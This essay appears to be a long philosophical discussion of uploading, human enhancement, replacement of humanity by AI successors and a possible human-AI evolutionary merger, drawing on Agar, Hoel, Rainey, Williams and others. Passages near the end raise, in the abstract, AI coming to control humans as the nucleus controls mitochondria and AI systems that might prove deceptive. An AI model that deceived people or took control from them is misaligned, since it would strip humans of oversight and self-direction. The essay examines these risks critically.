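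Agar also proposes a wager about uploading. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could behave as if it understood things without understanding anything. If he is right, uploading might kill the person, and nobody would find out, because the upload would still say it felt fine. Agar thinks someone who wrongly refused would lose much less, since doctors who could scan a whole brain could probably also keep a body healthy for a long time.

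The stakes may not favour refusing to upload. Suppose refusing gives someone another 100 years of life, while uploading gives 10,000 years with a 10 percent chance that the upload will not be conscious. Uploading then offers 9,000 expected years against 100. This comparison should not persuade people who would not risk the next century for any number of later ones, or who can put off the decision, but others might reasonably take the chance.

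Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, argues in *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future* that keeping humanity human should be a goal in its own right. He admits that "human" is a subjective term, so he proposes a "Shakespeare Test". The test is whether a future civilization could still appreciate Shakespeare, and whether its life would still include the things he wrote about, such as lovers, enemies, and parents and children.

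Even gradual enhancement might fail this test. Hoel uses a formula for when altruism can evolve, *rb* + *Be* > *c*, where *c* is the fitness an altruist loses by acting, *b* is the benefit to relatives, *r* is how closely related they are, and *Be* is the further benefit to the group. Suppose courage lowers its owner's fitness by 3 points but adds 1 point through relatives and 4 through the group. Selection can preserve it, because 5 is more than 3. But parents choosing genes for their own child would have little reason to count the 4 points that go to other people, and might prefer good looks or competitiveness. Hoel expects the result to resemble the Greek gods, who were beautiful and gifted but terrible to live with. Biologists disagree about how strongly selection acts on groups, and plenty of parents would choose kindness. Still, the formula shows how choices that each seemed good for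 one child could together remove a trait that everyone valued.

Hoel's general argument is less consistent. He claims that people cannot judge inhuman societies by human ethics, because a concept like murder would mean nothing to a mind that could make infinite copies of itself. If that is true, he can't use human ethics to condemn those societies, yet he calls most of them horrors. A better argument would be that people should not gamble everything on a future they cannot evaluate.

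The American Scholar discusses the related view of Leon Kass, a conservative bioethicist, that human dignity depends on limits and that repugnance can express a wisdom people cannot put into words. The magazine objects that racial mixing once disgusted many people too. Only Kass's point about effort survives this objection. Someone who practises the piano for ten years has something that a person who bought the skill in an afternoon does not, although this would hardly justify denying the second person the skill.

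Hoel's more serious worry is that intelligent machines may feel nothing. In Searle's best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in the language by looking up symbols in rule books. Hoel cites a 2020 survey in which fewer than 18 percent of philosophers thought that this arrangement understands Chinese. He also worked on integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on how a physical system combines information, so a perfect simulation of a brain might have no experiences. In the same survey, however, about 39 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. And on integrated information theory, an AI running on a different kind of hardware might be conscious. We do not yet know whether our successors would feel anything, which is a good reason not to hand the world over to them until we do.

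The people now alive have not agreed to be replaced. Succession could in principle be peaceful. If everyone decided to have no more children, the last human would die within about 120 years. But some people would certainly refuse, and the plan's supporters would then have to stop them from having children or give up the plan.

Even people with no children may need others to come after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do would seem pointless if we knew that humanity would end soon after our own deaths. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little reason to begin a project that would take fifty years. AI successors would preserve only some of this motivation. A physicist might be happy for a machine to finish her theory, but a cure for cancer would have no use if there were no humans left to treat.

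### Better for whom

Suppose that eight billion living people each have 40 good years left, or 320 billion in all, and that replacing them would create 80 billion artificial minds with 1,000 good years each. The artificial minds would have 80 trillion good years, 250 times as many. If value is impersonal, meaning that a good life adds to the world whoever lives it, the replacement looks like an enormous improvement. If value has to be value *for* someone who exists, the living lose 320 billion good years and nobody gains, because minds that were never created would not be missing anything.

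Each view has consequences that are hard to accept. The impersonal view would also justify killing everyone to replace them with happier humans. The other view, taken strictly, runs into the non-identity problem. It gives people no reason to clean up pollution that will make life worse in 300 years if the cleanup would change who is born. Most people who have thought about it want a view somewhere in between, but philosophers have not agreed on one.

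Even the impersonal view supports replacement only if humans and their successors can't both live well. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Successors who could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to its present inhabitants, and the total would then include 320 billion good human years as well as the successors' 80 trillion. Dietrich would object that humans harm other animals, but he would need to show that no law or change of diet could prevent this. Competition is a more serious obstacle, because it might eliminate successors who were willing to leave any resources unused.

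The other dispute is about whether humans may favour their own species. The philosopher Peter Singer has compared favouring humans merely because they are human to racism, and on his view preferring ourselves to machines with equal interests would be a prejudice. Bernard Williams disagreed in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who came to run the Earth and concluded, after careful thought, that it would be better off without us. Williams thought a human could reasonably refuse to side with them, however good their reasoning was.

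Racists also appeal to loyalty, so loyalty alone can't justify favoring humans over better minds. But partiality and prejudice are different in ordinary life. A father may feed his own daughter first without believing that other children matter less, but he has no right to take their food to give her a second helping. By the same standard, people could decline to make way for better minds, but they would not be entitled to enslave or torture them.

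Someone who believes that value is impersonal and that loyalty to humans is a prejudice should accept human replacement if successors would live better and the two could not share the world. Rejecting either belief is enough to avoid this conclusion. If something has value only when it is good for someone who exists, the successors' future happiness is no reason to create them. If partiality toward humans is legitimate, humans may keep their place in the world even though successors could do more with it.

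### Two lineages becoming one

Humans and AI might also combine in a major evolutionary transition, as two microbes did when they formed the first complex cell. One gave rise to the cell's nucleus and the other to the mitochondria that power it, and neither can now reproduce alone. In their 2025 PNAS paper *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could become equally interdependent and form one evolutionary individual, a unit that selection favours or eliminates as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) explains that humans might then provide reproduction and energy, while AI served as the information hub. Rainey and Hochberg mention as early signs that AI already influences whom people date and what jobs they get, and that people increasingly rely on it to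 remember and decide things.

Dependence alone would not make the idea literally true. People and modern wheat depend on each other, but children do not inherit a family strain of wheat. Selection can act on human-AI pairs only if the pairs themselves meet Lewontin's conditions. In particular, a child would have to inherit a version of its parents' AI along with their genes.

Paul Rainey argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that a simple rule could make humans and AI reproduce as a unit. For example, a law could require everyone to carry an AI device, and require parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Nobody would have to put anything into the children's cells. Rainey calls such an outside arrangement a scaffold, because it makes a group reproduce as a unit before the group can do so on its own.

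His laboratory demonstrated the principle with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put mixtures of them into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 mixtures closest to an even balance, which looked yellow, and used samples of about 100 cells from each to start two new wells. After 35 rounds, the mixtures were still yellow. When the researchers chose the 30 wells at random instead, green took over everywhere, because green cells grow faster. Selection on whole communities had overcome selection among the cells inside them. But the researchers enforced the rule throughout, and the bacteria had not yet evolved a way to keep the balance themselves.

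A small example shows why the copying matters. Suppose each child has one parent, and a tenth of families have an AI that helps them raise three children while the rest raise two. If every child receives a copy of the parent's AI, families with the helpful AI will make up 14 percent of the next generation and about 86 percent after ten generations. If every child instead receives a random AI from a shop where a tenth of the AIs are the helpful kind, the share will stay at 10 percent.

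AI today is much more like the shop. Parents pass on phones, apps and subscriptions, as Rainey points out, but companies own the underlying models and replace them for everyone at once. A model spreads by attracting subscribers, whether or not they have children. Models also replace one another far faster than people do, so selection for whatever keeps users subscribing could easily outpace selection for whatever helps families, as with the mutant particles in Lewontin's mould.

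### A partner made by the other partner

AI is a human product, unlike the microbes that formed the complex cell, which began as separate species. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, examines what can happen when a lineage produces something new from within itself. Usually the new thing remains a part or a tool, like a duplicated gene or a language. Occasionally it becomes a separate lineage, like the contagious cancer that began in the cells of a single dog and now spreads from dog to dog. Rainey adds a third possibility, which he calls an autogenic transition, in which the product becomes part of what parents pass on to their offspring and selection begins to act on the combination. He thinks people could easily miss such a transition with AI because they would still think of AI as a tool.

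He describes three routes. In the first, AI remains a lasting infrastructure that doesn't reproduce, much like today's language models. It influences which people do well, but human-AI pairs have no offspring of their own. In the second, AI systems that copy themselves form partnerships with humans. In the third, families hand down AI systems, as in his earlier proposal. Only the second and third routes could produce a new individual in the full sense.

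Businesses might merge with AI sooner than families do. Companies compete, but they don't normally have offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that if an AI held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy it to a new site, where it would recruit new staff and run things the same way. Fast-food chains already do something like this with a manual, but an AI could do it much more thoroughly. The market would then select among combinations of company and AI. The staff would be people who were good at following the AI's instructions, since it would have hired and trained them.

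At first, people would still direct a good deal of this. For example, a parliament that required children to inherit their parents' AI could repeal the law. But Rainey expects selection to make people and AI more dependent on each other until the pairing lasts without a law. Repealing the law would then do little to separate them, because they would depend on each other much as cells and mitochondria do.

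He also warns that evolutionary theory does not guarantee the leading role to the partner that began the process. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. If AI were better placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information, humans could end up in the same position, essential to the whole but having lost all four of the powers that make up mastery of evolution. Before that stage, a government or religious group might act like Lewis's Conditioners by tampering with the AI that children inherit. Rainey considered such tampering a danger in 2023.

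Michael Hochberg, Rainey's co-author, is more relaxed. He observes that many of the great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and yet led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true, but complexity and stability would not make up for the loss to a person who, unlike a mitochondrion, wants to decide how to live. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), the two biologists want people to steer the process towards cooperation while keeping human agency. Rainey writes in a later paper that the parts have lost autonomy in every known case, which suggests that this would be hard.

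If humans and AI became one evolutionary individual, they would not necessarily become one mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes five levels of integration. At the lowest, a person can put the AI away and think as before. At the highest, the person and the AI would jointly maintain memories of events, use them for many purposes, and revise them in light of the person's goals. Shi judges that AI support for memory and planning is already common but that nobody has established a case of the highest level.

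The distinction matters because Hoel fears a merger of minds even more than a loss of independence. After surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, patients can behave as if they had two streams of consciousness. Hoel infers that connecting two people's brains closely enough might turn two streams into one. If billions of people were connected this way, a single mind might replace all of theirs. Rainey's proposal doesn't require such a merger, since a family could hand down an AI for centuries while each member kept thinking their own thoughts.

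### Merger as insurance

Estep thinks agency is already passing from people to AI, and he recommends merger as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance. If AI comes to do everything better than we do, people who remain separate from it may have nothing useful left to do, while those who have merged with it would share its abilities. He believes the merger has already begun, because language models learned from human writing and reason in human concepts. He proposes that AI systems design the technology to take it further, and he doesn't expect the resulting hybrids to look human. A hybrid might represent one person or a group of any size.

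Training AI on human writing passes on culture but doesn't preserve any person. Tolstoy, for example, has not merged with the language models trained on *War and Peace*. A hybrid that represented a whole town might speak well for its inhabitants without keeping any of them alive. Estep's argument is much stronger if merger means extending living people's minds while they remain conscious and recognizably themselves. But merger would then be a kind of gradual enhancement, and nobody yet knows how far that could go.

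Merger is a poor hedge against harmful AI because it depends on the same AI systems it is meant to protect against. If those systems turned out to be deceptive, connecting them to people's brains would make matters worse. Merger offers better protection against human irrelevance, although perhaps not for long. In the mid-2000s, teams of humans and computers could beat the best chess programs playing alone, but the programs then improved so much that a human partner had little to add. Similarly, in a competitive economy, a hybrid whose human part contributed nothing would have a reason to drop that part.

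Estep also suggests merging the major AI systems with one another. This would end the competition between them, but it would create a singleton that people would have to trust with everything at once.

### What "higher" would have to mean

Advocates of enhancement, succession and merger all promise a higher form of existence. Someone who makes that claim should be able to show that:

- there would be someone there to experience it;
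- it would be better by some standard other than power, complexity or reproductive success;
- those living it would find it good, and would be free to conclude that it wasn't;
- it would keep most of what people have reason to value, or offer something that makes up for the loss;
- the higher beings would treat weaker ones well;
- people could reach it without wronging anyone already alive, and could turn back if it went badly.

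How a successor treats weaker beings is a useful test of its worth because we can judge this without understanding its art or science. A chimpanzee can likewise tell whether it is in a cage without understanding a symphony. A successor that began by getting rid of its predecessors would fail the test. Humans also do badly on it, as Dietrich complains, so successors could improve on us in a way we would recognize.

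Only someone who has lived both the old life and the new one can judge which is better. John Stuart Mill proposed this method for ranking pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861), relying on people who had experienced both bodily and intellectual ones. Someone who had enhanced themselves gradually and remembered their old life well could be such a judge, but an AI that had never been human could not, however intelligent it was. Even the enhanced person might be unreliable, since the changes could have altered their standards along with their abilities, as happened to the nurse who turned down her distress in small steps. It would help if some people tried the change for a year, reversed it, and then said whether they wanted it back.

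The hardest thing to establish about future minds is whether they would be conscious. Susan Schneider, a philosopher, and Edwin Turner, an astrophysicist, proposed testing whether an AI that had never encountered human talk about consciousness would come up with the idea on its own. Today's language models have read a vast amount of such talk, so their descriptions of inner life prove very little. A developer could train a model on text with all of it removed, but that would exclude most novels and much everyday conversation. Enhanced humans would have been conscious beforehand and could report changes, but their reports would not settle the question either. If surgeons replaced part of a brain with a chip that sent the same signals to the rest of it, the patient would report that nothing had changed, whether or not that was true.
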